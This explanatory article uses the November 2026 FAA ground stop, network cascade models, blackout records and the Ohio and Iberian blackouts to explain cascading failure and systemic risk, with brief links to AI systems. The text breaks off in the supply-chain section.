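# Cascading failures in disasters, complex operations and supply chains, and what they teach about systemic risk from AI

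## What is a cascading failure, and why does AI safety study it?

In a cascading failure, one part of a system breaks down and causes others to break down in turn, so that the damage far exceeds the first fault. Engineers know the pattern from power grids and computer networks, and economists know it from banks and supply chains. On 13 November 2026, for example, work on a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures across the United States. The halt was the longest of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (Mitchell, 2026).

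### From one router to a national ground stop

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave the fullest account of the sequence when he testified to a House subcommittee on 1 December. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the trouble began on 21 October, when a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, tried and failed to install a new piece of equipment at El Dorado. He came back on 13 November, not knowing that the primary fiber line had a fault. The fault made the connection unstable, and he could not configure the router properly, but he forced the change through anyway. That set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and messages flooded the network.

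The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, overloaded aging copper lines. The same network carries both the controllers' radio links and their radar data, and both began to drop in and out. *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026), citing an FAA statement of 15 November, reports trouble at 17 of the 22 en-route centers, which handle aircraft flying high between airports, and at several of the facilities that guide planes in and out of airports. Some frequencies and radars kept working throughout. But Mitchell writes that FAA staff knew only that the network had overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy decided to stop departures. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

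Other details are less certain. Duffy first said the problem affected all the en-route centers, as Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) reported that day in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*. The flight counts also differ, though their order of magnitude is reliable enough. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, cites an FAA figure of more than 12,000 cancellations on the Friday alone, while Burke (2026), in *‘Incompatibility Between Two Different Network Routers’ Caused FAA Air Ground-Stop Network Shutdown*, gives nearly 10,000 for the halt and its aftermath together. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives a broader measure of more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers disrupted over three days.

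The cause is also disputed. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fiber made worse. This is compatible with Bedford's account, but it mainly faults the equipment rather than the technician who forced the installation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says the newly installed device, which it made, was not a router and worked as configured. Each party has a stake in the explanation. Bedford was defending a request for $50 billion to modernize air traffic control, which the administration had raised from $30 billion within days of the halt. The Department of Transportation has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

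Breaking this event down into its trigger, path, amplification and containment helps people trying to prevent another like it.

The trigger was a forced configuration change on a faulty line, an ordinary mistake like most triggers. L3Harris had done similar work at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, and no national halt followed.

The failure spread through the FAA's shared network. L3Harris has operated the network since 2002 and counts more than 4,400 connected facilities in its *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)*. The failure spread partly through a backup line, even though the FAA keeps backup lines to make the network safer.

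Amplification is whatever makes the damage grow as a failure spreads. Here the routers could broadcast, so a problem at one site could create traffic at many, and the old lines had too little capacity to carry it. The damage grew again at the airlines, where a halt of less than five hours left aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, and cancellations went on for days.

L3Harris helped contain the failure by blocking traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the network stabilized. The FAA's ground stop delayed flights and did not repair the network, but it limited the danger by keeping more aircraft out of airspace that controllers might lose sight of. Duffy later told senators that inadequate network monitoring had contributed to the outage, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Inadequate monitoring is a weakness in containment, which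 retraining the technician would not fix.

### Cascades, common causes and coincidences

Large failures do not all work like this one, and two other kinds look much the same from a distance.

In a cascade, each failure causes the next. When a power line fails, its load shifts to neighboring lines, and one of those may then overload and fail too.

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a weakness or a supplier, and no part's failure causes another's. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The fault did not spread between computers, because each had received the same bad file.

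A compound event needs no causal link at all: independent hazards coincide. On 15 June 1991 Typhoon Yunya crossed the Philippine island of Luzon while the volcano Pinatubo was erupting. Rain soaked the falling ash, and the wet ash brought down roofs that might have survived either hazard alone. (Climate researchers often use the term more widely, to include hazards with a shared driver.)

The distinction between cascades, common-cause failures and compound events matters because the remedies differ. Operators can stop a cascade by cutting the path it spreads along or by slowing it down. Cutting connections does nothing against a common-cause failure, since every part already contains the weakness, but using varied parts or releasing updates to a few machines at a time helps. These measures do little against a compound event. Planners need enough reserve to cope with both hazards at once,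 and some idea of how often the two will coincide.

A small calculation shows how much a shared weakness can cost. Suppose that two communication links each fail on one day in a hundred. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both links are down on one day in 10,000. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that takes out both. The chance of losing both on a given day becomes

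0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108,

or about one day in 925. The second link is the same product at the same price, and most of its protective value has gone. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the beta factor. It is often the hardest number in the sum to estimate, because failures of both links at once are rare.

Real events can be hard to classify. Ryan (2026) reports in *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* that on 21 September 2026 a primary FAA circuit failed while its backup fiber line was out of service because of a cut. Shepardson (2026), in *Thousands of US flights snarled due to FAA telecom problem*, describes halts at major airports in New York and Boston. If the two faults had separate origins, this was a compound event, and investigators should ask how long the FAA was running on one line. If a single cause took out both lines, it was a common-cause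 failure, and engineers should look at where the lines run.

The November ground stop was a cascade with an underlying common-cause weakness. Isolating two sites ended the cascade, but another router of the same type could still have started a new one. After the network recovered, the FAA addressed that risk by switching off the same function on about 60 similar routers elsewhere in the country.

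### How systems come to depend on each other

A failure can only travel where one system needs another, or where something else ties them together. Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, set out the classification that most later work uses. An interdependency in their sense runs both ways, with each system affecting the other. Air traffic control needs its telecommunications network and the network can run without air traffic control, so that relation is a plain dependency. The same four kinds of link occur in both cases:

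- Physical: a system needs the material output of another. A coal-fired power plant needs the coal that trains deliver, and the railway needs electricity for its signals. After the ground stop, many a flight could not leave because its aircraft was standing in another city.
- Cyber: a system needs information that arrives over a network, as controllers need radar data.
- Geographic: two systems stand so close together that one local event can damage both. A power cable and a telephone line on the same bridge are the usual sort of case.
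- Logical: the link runs through something else, typically a human decision, a rule or a market. Duffy's order grounded aircraft even in regions whose en-route centers had no fault.

Geographic links differ from the other types in that neither system has to depend on the other, and they typically produce a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Logical links don't appear on any wiring diagram, so an engineer who mapped every cable in the FAA's network would still have missed the step that stopped the most flights.

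How far a failure spreads also depends on the slack between steps. Two steps are tightly coupled when there is so little slack or time between them that a fault passes on before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling one of two conditions for accidents that he thought no design could rule out. A buffer is spare stock, capacity or time that absorbs a disruption before it spreads. Air traffic control has good buffers against the loss of one radio frequency. Scribner notes that, according to the FAA, switching to backup equipment seldom takes more than 60 seconds, and aircraft carry reserve fuel, which gives controllers time to bring them down. Airline schedules are much tighter, because a spare aircraft and crew cost money even when nothing goes wrong. As a result, the halt did little harm in the air but a great deal in the terminals.

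Buffers run out, though, and some are less independent than they look. For example, the copper line at El Dorado, where the flood started, was a backup.

### Three fields that study these failures

Disaster research examines how earthquakes, floods, blackouts and other shocks damage societies, and how one kind of damage sets off another. Researchers visit disaster areas, interview survivors and officials, read public inquiries, collect outage records and build computer models of infrastructure. They know a good deal about the mechanisms, but frequencies are harder to estimate because large disasters are few and no two are alike.

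Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed resilience engineering in the mid-2000s. They define resilience as the ability to keep working, adapt and recover when conditions exceed what anyone planned for, and they study how people do this in cockpits, hospitals, power plants and large software services. Most of the evidence comes from watching people at work and reconstructing incidents, and it is detailed but seldom statistical.

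Supply chain researchers track how disruptions spread from firm to firm, and they have the best quantitative data of the three fields. Economists can often see which companies buy from which, and can match those links with data on sales, inventories and share prices. An earthquake that closes some suppliers and spares others is close to an experiment, because economists can compare customers of the closed firms with similar companies that bought elsewhere.

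### Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk, as these fields and finance use the term, is the risk that the connections between a system's parts will cause the whole system to fail, not only some of its parts. The standard example is a bank whose collapse imposes losses on its lenders, which then cut off credit to others. The danger a bank poses to the system depends as much on who has lent to it as on its own accounts.

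The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" as a legal category for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It puts extra duties on the model's provider, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, lists four risks to assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

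The two meanings overlap, because the legal definition requires that the harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers. But none of the four risks in the code requires one system's failure to bring down another. And a small model well below the training threshold could be a systemic risk in the older sense if enough hospitals or banks relied on it for the same job. Unless the text mentions the law, "systemic risk" here means the risk that a whole system fails.

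### Why AI researchers turned to these fields

Neither Bedford nor L3Harris has said that AI played any part in the ground stop. The case is relevant to AI safety because AI systems increasingly have a similar structure.

Much of the early work on AI safety examined whether a single powerful model would do what its designers intended. That question remains open, but a model that passes every test on its own can still be part of a dangerous larger system. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) warned that when many applications are built on one model, they inherit its defects. The 60 routers were in the same position, on a much smaller scale. AI agents, which are models that use tools to take actions over many steps with limited human direction, add another risk. When agents hand work to other agents, an error can spread from one to the next faster than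 people can read.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside drew on studies of nuclear and aerospace accidents to argue that a competent, well-intentioned AI developer could still cause a disaster through organizational failures.

AI safety researchers also study cascading failures in other fields because those fields have better data. Engineers have decades of records on blackouts and on pumps that failed in pairs, and economists can trace an earthquake's effects through thousands of firms. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The systems change every few months, and the companies that run them largely decide how much to publish when something goes wrong.

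## How does a small failure become a large one?

Most failures stay small. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) sorts 14 years of power-line outages at one North American utility into 6,687 separate incidents. In 84% of them, no more lines failed after the initial outages. In the other 16%, the outages spread to more lines, and researchers who model cascades are trying to explain why.

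Most models of cascading failure treat a system as a network of nodes, such as substations, routers or banks, joined by links. A node's degree is the number of links it has. The models differ in their rules for how one node's failure causes another to fail, and a remedy that works under one rule may be useless under another.

### Load that moves elsewhere

When a part fails, other parts usually have to take over its work. Suppose three identical power lines run between two cities. Each carries 100 megawatts and can carry up to 120. If one fails, the other two have to carry 150 megawatts each, so they fail as well. In general, when one of n equal lines fails, the load on each remaining line rises by a fraction 1/(n − 1). To survive the loss of one line, a set of three therefore needs spare capacity equal to 50% of its normal load, while a set of eleven needs only 10%.

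Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), applied this idea to whole networks. In their model every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Each node can handle somewhat more than it carries at the start:

capacity = (1 + a) × initial load

Here a is the tolerance, so a = 0.2 means a margin of 20%. Motter and Lai removed one node, recalculated the shortest paths, and removed every node whose load now exceeded its capacity. They repeated the last two steps until no more nodes failed. The diverted traffic can go through any node on a new shortest path, whether or not that node is a neighbor of the failed one.

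They tried this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest. When each node could carry 20% more than its initial load, removing the node with the highest load disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its initial load, the connected part of the network shrank by more than 20%. Removing a node at random rarely did much harm, since most nodes carry little traffic. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no single removal started a cascade, even with a margin of only 5%.

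The uneven networks do badly partly because each node's spare capacity is proportional to its normal load. With a 20% margin, a node that normally carries little traffic can take on only a little more, but it may suddenly have to carry traffic that used to run through one of the busiest nodes.

Electricity does not follow shortest paths, though. In *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies*, Spiewak, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) used a standard approximation of electrical flow on a model of the western US grid with 17,544 lines. They removed one heavily loaded line at a time and called a blackout large if it cut off at least 20% of demand. Large blackouts were a serious risk when lines could carry less than twice their initial load, and very rare when they could carry more. Each large blackout followed a quiet phase in which few lines were overloaded and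 nearly all customers still had power. This phase lasted longer when lines had more spare capacity, so a margin too small to stop a cascade can still give operators time to stop it.

Servers that share a large website's traffic fail in much the same way, but their overload can also sustain itself after the original cause is gone.

### Failure once enough neighbors have failed

Some parts of a system can survive the failure of one neighbor but not of several. A bank, for example, may absorb one borrower's default but fail after three. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each node a threshold, which is the fraction of its neighbors that have to fail before it fails too. Watts meant the model to apply to fads and riots as much as to power grids.

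In Watts's model, a node fails when the fraction of its neighbors that have failed reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.18, one failed neighbor brings down a node with five neighbors (1/5 = 0.20) but not a node with six (1/6 ≈ 0.17). Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbor is enough to bring it down, and he worked out when a network has enough vulnerable nodes for a single failure to spread everywhere.

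Follow a random link away from a failed node. Well-connected nodes sit at the end of more links, so the chance of arriving at a node of degree k is k × p(k)/z, where p(k) is the share of nodes with that degree and z is the average degree. If the node is vulnerable it fails, and its other k − 1 links are now exposed. A small failure can grow without limit when each exposed link leads on average to more than one new one:

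Σ k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) / z > 1

where v(k) is the share of nodes of degree k that are vulnerable. Extra links push this sum in both directions. They give a failure more ways out of each node, but they also make each node harder to topple. Very sparse networks are therefore safe because failures have nowhere to go, and very dense ones because few nodes are vulnerable. Large cascades happen in between.

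The dense end of that range is more worrying, because a network there can survive several hundred shocks, giving its operator good reason to call it safe, before one takes it down. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes near each end. In sparse networks, with an average degree of 1.05, cascades came in all sizes and followed a power law, with their frequency falling as a fixed power of their size. In dense networks, with an average degree of 6.14, almost every shock died out immediately, but a single one, no different from the others, took down the entire network.

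In this model, networks were more fragile when their nodes' thresholds varied more, because some nodes failed easily and still had many links. More variation in the number of links per node made networks more resistant to random shocks, because the nodes that failed most easily had few links through which to pass a failure on.

### Counting failures without a map

Watts's condition depends on how many new failures each failure causes. A branching process keeps that number but ignores how the network is connected. The average number of new failures per failure is the propagation rate, r.

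If a cascade begins with N failures, they cause rN more on average. Those cause r²N, and so on. The expected total is

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than one. (To check this, call the total T. Everything after the first term is r times the whole series, so T = N + rT.) A propagation rate of 0.5 thus doubles the initial damage, a rate of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a rate of 0.99 by a hundred.

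Under this formula, a small reduction in r lowers the expected damage most when r is close to 1. Lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected damage, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces it by only a sixth. Better maintenance reduces N, and the damage falls in proportion. Isolating faults sooner reduces r, which can lower the damage far more, but only if r was high.

Cascades vary widely in size around the average. Suppose a cascade begins with one failure, and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent rare events do. At a rate of 0.9, 41% of cascades stop at the first failure, and a few very long ones bring the average up to ten. Above a rate of one, the average size has no finite value, and a cascade can run until nothing is left to break, though at a rate of 1.5 about 42% still die out. At exactly one, cascade sizes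 follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2, the same exponent that Watts found in his sparse networks.

The basic model assumes a fixed rate and an endless supply of parts. In a real grid, a cascade slows as it runs out of lines, so a naive estimate of the rate comes out too low. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues corrected for this in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (2006). Different kinds of outage can also trigger one another. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) counted those effects in a simulated grid and found that the grid was closer to the critical rate of one than it appeared from each kind of outage alone.

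### Two networks that need each other

A power station needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence in its simplest form. Two networks have the same number of nodes, and each node in one is paired with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and the node still belongs to the core of its own network, the one connected cluster with a sizable share of all nodes.

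When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second network fail too, which cuts other nodes off from the second network's core. The partners of those nodes then fail in the first network, cutting off still more nodes. The failures go back and forth until every node in each core has its partner in the other core, or until no core is left.

The calculation is short enough to follow for random networks with an average degree of 4. Start with a single network. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and S the share that belongs to the core. In a random network, the chance that a node has no link at all to the core is e^(−4S), so

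S = p(1 − e^(−4S))

When S is small, the right side is close to 4pS. A small core can therefore sustain itself as long as 4p is greater than one, or until 75% of the nodes are gone. As the losses approach 75%, the core shrinks smoothly to nothing.

In the coupled pair, a node needs a link to the core in both networks, so the factor in brackets appears twice:

M = p(1 − e^(−4M))²

where M is the share of nodes in the common core. The square changes everything. When M is small, the right side is close to 16pM², which is far smaller than M, so a small common core cannot sustain itself. The core cannot fade away gradually, because the sizes it would have to pass through on the way down are impossible.

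Buldyrev and colleagues found that the core vanishes when p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, falls below 2.4554 divided by the average degree. (Their abstract gives 2.445, apparently by mistake.) For an average degree of 4 the threshold is 0.614, so the pair of networks collapses once about 39% of the nodes are lost. Just before that point the common core still holds 31% of all nodes, and just after it the core is gone. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes in the core.

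A few very well-connected hubs help a single network withstand random failures, but they make a coupled pair of networks more vulnerable. A hub's partner in the other network may have only one or two links, and if that partner drops out, the hub fails too.

In this model, a small increase in damage can tip the network into collapse, but the collapse takes many steps. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes a long plateau near the threshold, during which the core shrinks very slowly before it falls apart. The review suggests that a small effort during the plateau could save the system. Spiewak and colleagues found a similar quiet phase in a quite different model, which makes it more plausible that the phase is a general feature of large cascades. Both models measure time in steps, so they don't show how long the phase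 would last in real time.

### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Valdez and colleagues warn that models like these show how a system could behave but do not predict what a particular one will do. Power grids are the best place to see how much this matters, because engineers know the physics of electrical flow and can compare simple models with more realistic ones.

When a line fails in a power grid, current redistributes itself over all parallel paths at once, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away rather than next door, as it would be in a model where failures pass from neighbor to neighbor. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much can be learned from a grid's wiring diagram without simulating its power flows. They took 40 areas of the eastern US grid,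 with 29,261 nodes in total, and removed up to ten nodes at a time, sometimes at random and sometimes by deliberate choice. Each time, they calculated how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach, which depends only on the wiring. Then they simulated the flows and measured the resulting blackout.

By both measures, deliberate attacks did more harm on average than random failures. In individual cases the measures often differed, with a correlation of only 0.477. Many disturbances with a loss of connections below 10% produced very large blackouts. Loss of connections gives a rough lower limit on the damage but is a poor guide to the upper limit.

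In 2009 Wang and Rong argued, from a model based on wiring, that an attacker could do disproportionate damage to the US grid by striking nodes with little traffic. Their paper alarmed officials and made the news. Hines and colleagues found instead that taking out the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out an average of 72% of demand, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Wang and Rong measured traffic differently. But someone who had protected substations based on the earlier paper would have spent the money in the wrong place.

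Adding the physics also shows that a small share of lines accounts for most overload failures. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada, with more than 100,000 lines, under 46 sets of real operating conditions from 2008 to 2013. Each simulated event began with the loss of three lines. Across all the conditions, only 10.8% of the links between sites failed from overload, and about 2% of all links accounted for about 85% of these failures. The vulnerable links tended to lie in the densely connected middle of the network. A link at the end of a branch is safer because power rerouted between other parts of the network does not pass through it.

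Yang and colleagues concluded that the same disturbance can do nothing one day and cause a large cascade the next, depending on where it strikes relative to that small set of vulnerable lines and how heavily the grid is loaded. Engineers can therefore strengthen the lines that keep failing, but the study cannot show how long the benefit would last. A stronger line carries more power before it trips, and the next weakest line may then start failing instead.

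### Do more connections help or harm?

Buldyrev's model seems to imply that engineers should keep power grids and communication networks apart. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network of similar layout. Then they made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied the share of power nodes connected to the communication network.

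They first ran a version of Buldyrev's model, and every added connection made the system weaker. Then they simulated the electrical flows and gave the communication network a job: it carried measurements to a control center, which could cut demand or generation in the right places before overloaded lines failed. They tried three designs:

- In the ideal design, communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working when the power fails.
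- In the intermediate design, a communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power.
- In the vulnerable design, the loss of a communication node immediately shuts down the generators and customers at that site.

In the first two designs, the grid became steadily more robust with more connections and was most robust when fully coupled. Coupling did harm only in the vulnerable design, and Korkali and colleagues note that industry standards aim to rule out such designs.

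The two results differ because in Buldyrev's model a connection can only pass on failures, so removing it can only help, whereas Korkali's connections also carry the information that stops a cascade. Korkali's model is closer to reality in this respect, but it also makes assumptions that favor coupling. Its control center always finds the best response from correct measurements, and no software fault or mistaken operator can do harm through it. Korkali and colleagues have shown how valuable a connection is when it works well, but not how many real connections do.

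Economists have also disagreed about whether mutual loans protect banks by sharing losses or spread trouble between them. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved that, in its model, having many such loans protects banks when losses are small but spreads trouble when losses are large.

Suppose ten banks have borrowed heavily from each other, each has $2 million to spare, and one loses $15 million. Its spare money covers $2 million, and the banks that lent to it lose the remaining $13 million. If the other nine lent it equal amounts, each loses about $1.4 million and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, with each borrowing from only one other, the first lender loses the full $13 million, fails, and passes $11 million to the next. In all, seven banks fail before the loss runs out.

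With a loss of $25 million, the fully linked system loses its advantage. Each of the nine lenders faces a loss of more than $2.5 million, and all ten banks fail. The fully linked network is the most stable of all until the loss exceeds the spare money of the whole system, here $20 million. Beyond that point it is as fragile as the ring. The networks that best withstand very large losses are made up of groups of banks with little lending between the groups, but depositors and other senior creditors of the failed bank then bear part of the loss that other banks would have absorbed.

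The result depends on a bank either paying its debts or defaulting. If losses instead pass on in strict proportion, as in some models of production networks, a ring is as stable as any other regular arrangement.

Together, these studies suggest that a connection through which help or losses can flow is useful as long as the other side has something to spare, but spreads the damage once the buffers are gone. A designer therefore needs to ask how large the buffers are compared with the worst plausible shock, and whether each side can run for a while without the other, rather than whether the system is too connected. Batteries, for example, are a cheap way to keep a communication site running for a while when the power fails.

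### What blackout records show

Records of real outages reflect all the mechanisms at work, mixed together, including any that the builders of a simulation left out. The most useful records come from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest and has published its outage data. Dobson and colleagues had no direct evidence of which outage caused which, so they grouped the outages by timing. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation.

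The published counts put limits on the propagation rate. The utility recorded 10,942 automatic outages, which protective equipment triggers without a planned decision. At least 2,426 of them were further failures, because the cascades contained 2,426 generations after the first, each with at least one outage. At most 4,255 were, because each of the 6,687 cascades had at least one initial outage. Dividing these limits by 10,942 gives an average propagation rate between 0.22 and 0.39, well below 1, the level at which cascades can sustain themselves. By the branching formula, each initial outage led to an average of about 1.3 to 1.6 outages in total, including itself.

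Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, reanalyzed the same data and found that cascades become harder to stop as they go on, a pattern the average hides. The number of cascades with k generations falls roughly as 1/k³. That curve implies that a first generation leads to a second about 17% of the time, a second to a third about 38%, and a fourth to a fifth about 61%.

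If the chance had stayed at 17% throughout, about one cascade in ten million would reach ten generations. According to Dobson's fit, about one in 200 does. During storms, about one in 27 does. Using a constant rate to estimate the risk of a large blackout from the many small ones would therefore understate it by a factor of tens of thousands. An increasing chance makes physical sense because each outage leaves the remaining lines more heavily loaded, as in Motter and Lai's model.

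The outages also often jump past neighboring lines. In 23% of steps from one generation to the next, the line that failed had just failed and come back. In 17% it was a neighbor, and in 60% it was neither. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles, and one in eight covered more than 400. This is strong evidence against models in which failures pass only to neighbors. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) instead maps which outages tend to follow which. Failures do spread locally on that map, but it looks quite different from the grid's wiring.

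These measurements come from a single utility, and Yang and colleagues checked their simulation against the same records, so the agreement between the simulation and the measurements is less independent than it looks. Sorting outages by time also cannot distinguish a true cascade from outages with a common cause. A storm that brings down four lines in forty minutes counts as a cascade of four generations, even if no outage had any effect on the next. This must account for part of the sharp rise in measured cascading during storms.

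Records of whole blackouts show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects estimates of the power-law exponent, which measures how fast frequency falls as size grows: 1.3 to 2.0 for North America, about 1.6 for New Zealand, 1.7 for Norway and 1.8 for China. When the exponent is below 2, the rare large blackouts do more damage in total than all the small ones. At 1.7, for instance, blackouts in each tenfold range of size do twice as much total damage as those in the range below. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* likewise attributes most of the total blackout risk in North America to large events.

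A power law fits only the largest events, which are sometimes a small part of the data. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), it fit 15% of events when their size was measured by the energy customers did not receive.

Researchers disagree about where the heavy tail comes from. Carreras and colleagues proposed that grids move toward the critical point on their own. Demand grows until lines begin to fail, engineers strengthen those lines, and demand grows again. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation. City sizes also follow a power law, and a blackout that takes out a city affects as many customers as the city has. In US data the exponents are 1.37 for cities and 1.31 for blackouts from 2002 to 2018, a difference within the margin of error. The match is impressive for customer counts, but it is harder to see how city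 sizes could explain Dobson's finding, which concerns the number of steps in a cascade, not customers. Both explanations may well be partly right.

The simple models give conflicting results, so they do not settle the matter. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), Motter and Lai's model mostly produces either tiny blackouts or near-total ones, and blackout sizes follow something like a power law only in small, barely connected networks. Valdez and colleagues trace the difference to how the models remove overloaded parts. Models that remove one overloaded line at a time and then recalculate the flows tend to give a power law, while models that remove all overloaded parts at once tend to give either tiny or near-total blackouts. In a real grid, the order in which lines fail depends on how fast each one heats up and how its protective switches are set.

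### Ohio in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

Two of the largest blackouts of recent decades show how much of a real cascade the models had described. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force published its final report in 2004. In the early afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, and its operators did not notice. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees that the utility had failed to trim, although each line was carrying less than its rated load. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and failed one after another. Shortly before 16:06, another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected because its protective equipment responded to the heavy load as if it were a short circuit. The rest of the cascade took about seven minutes.

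Most of this fits Motter and Lai's mechanism, as load moved from failed lines to others that could not carry it. The cascade also had a quiet phase of about an hour, like the one Spiewak and colleagues later described. The task force concluded that cutting off some 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that hour could have prevented the blackout, which eventually cut off about 61,800 megawatts.

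The models are weaker on how the Ohio cascade began and why nobody stopped it. The simulation by Hines and colleagues disconnects lines that are well above their limits, partly to represent lines that sag into vegetation, but the first three lines to disconnect in Ohio were below their limits. None of the grid models includes a control room whose alarms fail silently. The model by Korkali and colleagues comes closest, because in it a grid without a working link to its control center behaves like a grid with no control at all. The events in Ohio support their model in that sense, since losing a connection made the cascade worse.

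Overloaded lines did not drive the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The final report (2026) of an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, including grid oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and the rapid disconnection of power plants in Spain.

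Grid operators have to keep the voltage within limits, and power plants can help hold it down by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage rises too far, protective switches disconnect a plant to save its equipment. If that plant was absorbing reactive power, its loss raises the voltage further, and the next plant disconnects. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, operators had also calmed two oscillations with measures that raised the voltage as a side effect. Once the large disconnections began, just before 12:33, the peninsula lost power within about half a minute.

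This was a true cascade, since each disconnection helped cause the next. It also had a common-cause weakness, because so many plants had similar settings and reacted to the same rising voltage. The pattern loosely fits Watts's rule that a plant drops out once enough others have. The mutual dependence in Buldyrev's model played no part in starting the cascade. Mobile networks failed across both countries, but mainly afterward, as their batteries ran down.

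None of the grid simulations described here could have produced the Iberian blackout, because their cascades spread through overloaded lines and the approximation of electrical flow that Hines, Korkali, Spiewak and their colleagues used treats voltage as constant. Adding line capacity, the usual remedy for overload, might have prevented the Ohio blackout, but it would not have helped in Spain and could have made matters worse, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines push the voltage up.

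## How do disruptions travel through supply chains?

A blackout can spread across a continent in minutes, but a missing part usually takes days or weeks to stop a factory, because stock in warehouses and trucks keeps the production line running. The delay gives managers time to react, though some of their reactions make the disruption worse.

### Swings in orders and gaps in supply

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow from one stage to the next toward the supplier, even when nothing has broken. In the ripple effect, a supply disruption spreads to customers and suppliers further along the chain. *The Ripple effect in supply chains* (Ivanov, Sokolov and Dolgui, 2014) links the bullwhip effect to everyday randomness and the ripple effect to rare, severe events such as fires and floods. How far a ripple travels depends on the buffers along the way and on how quickly firms recover. In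 one of the paper's examples, a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico cost its customer Ericsson about $400 million in potential revenue.

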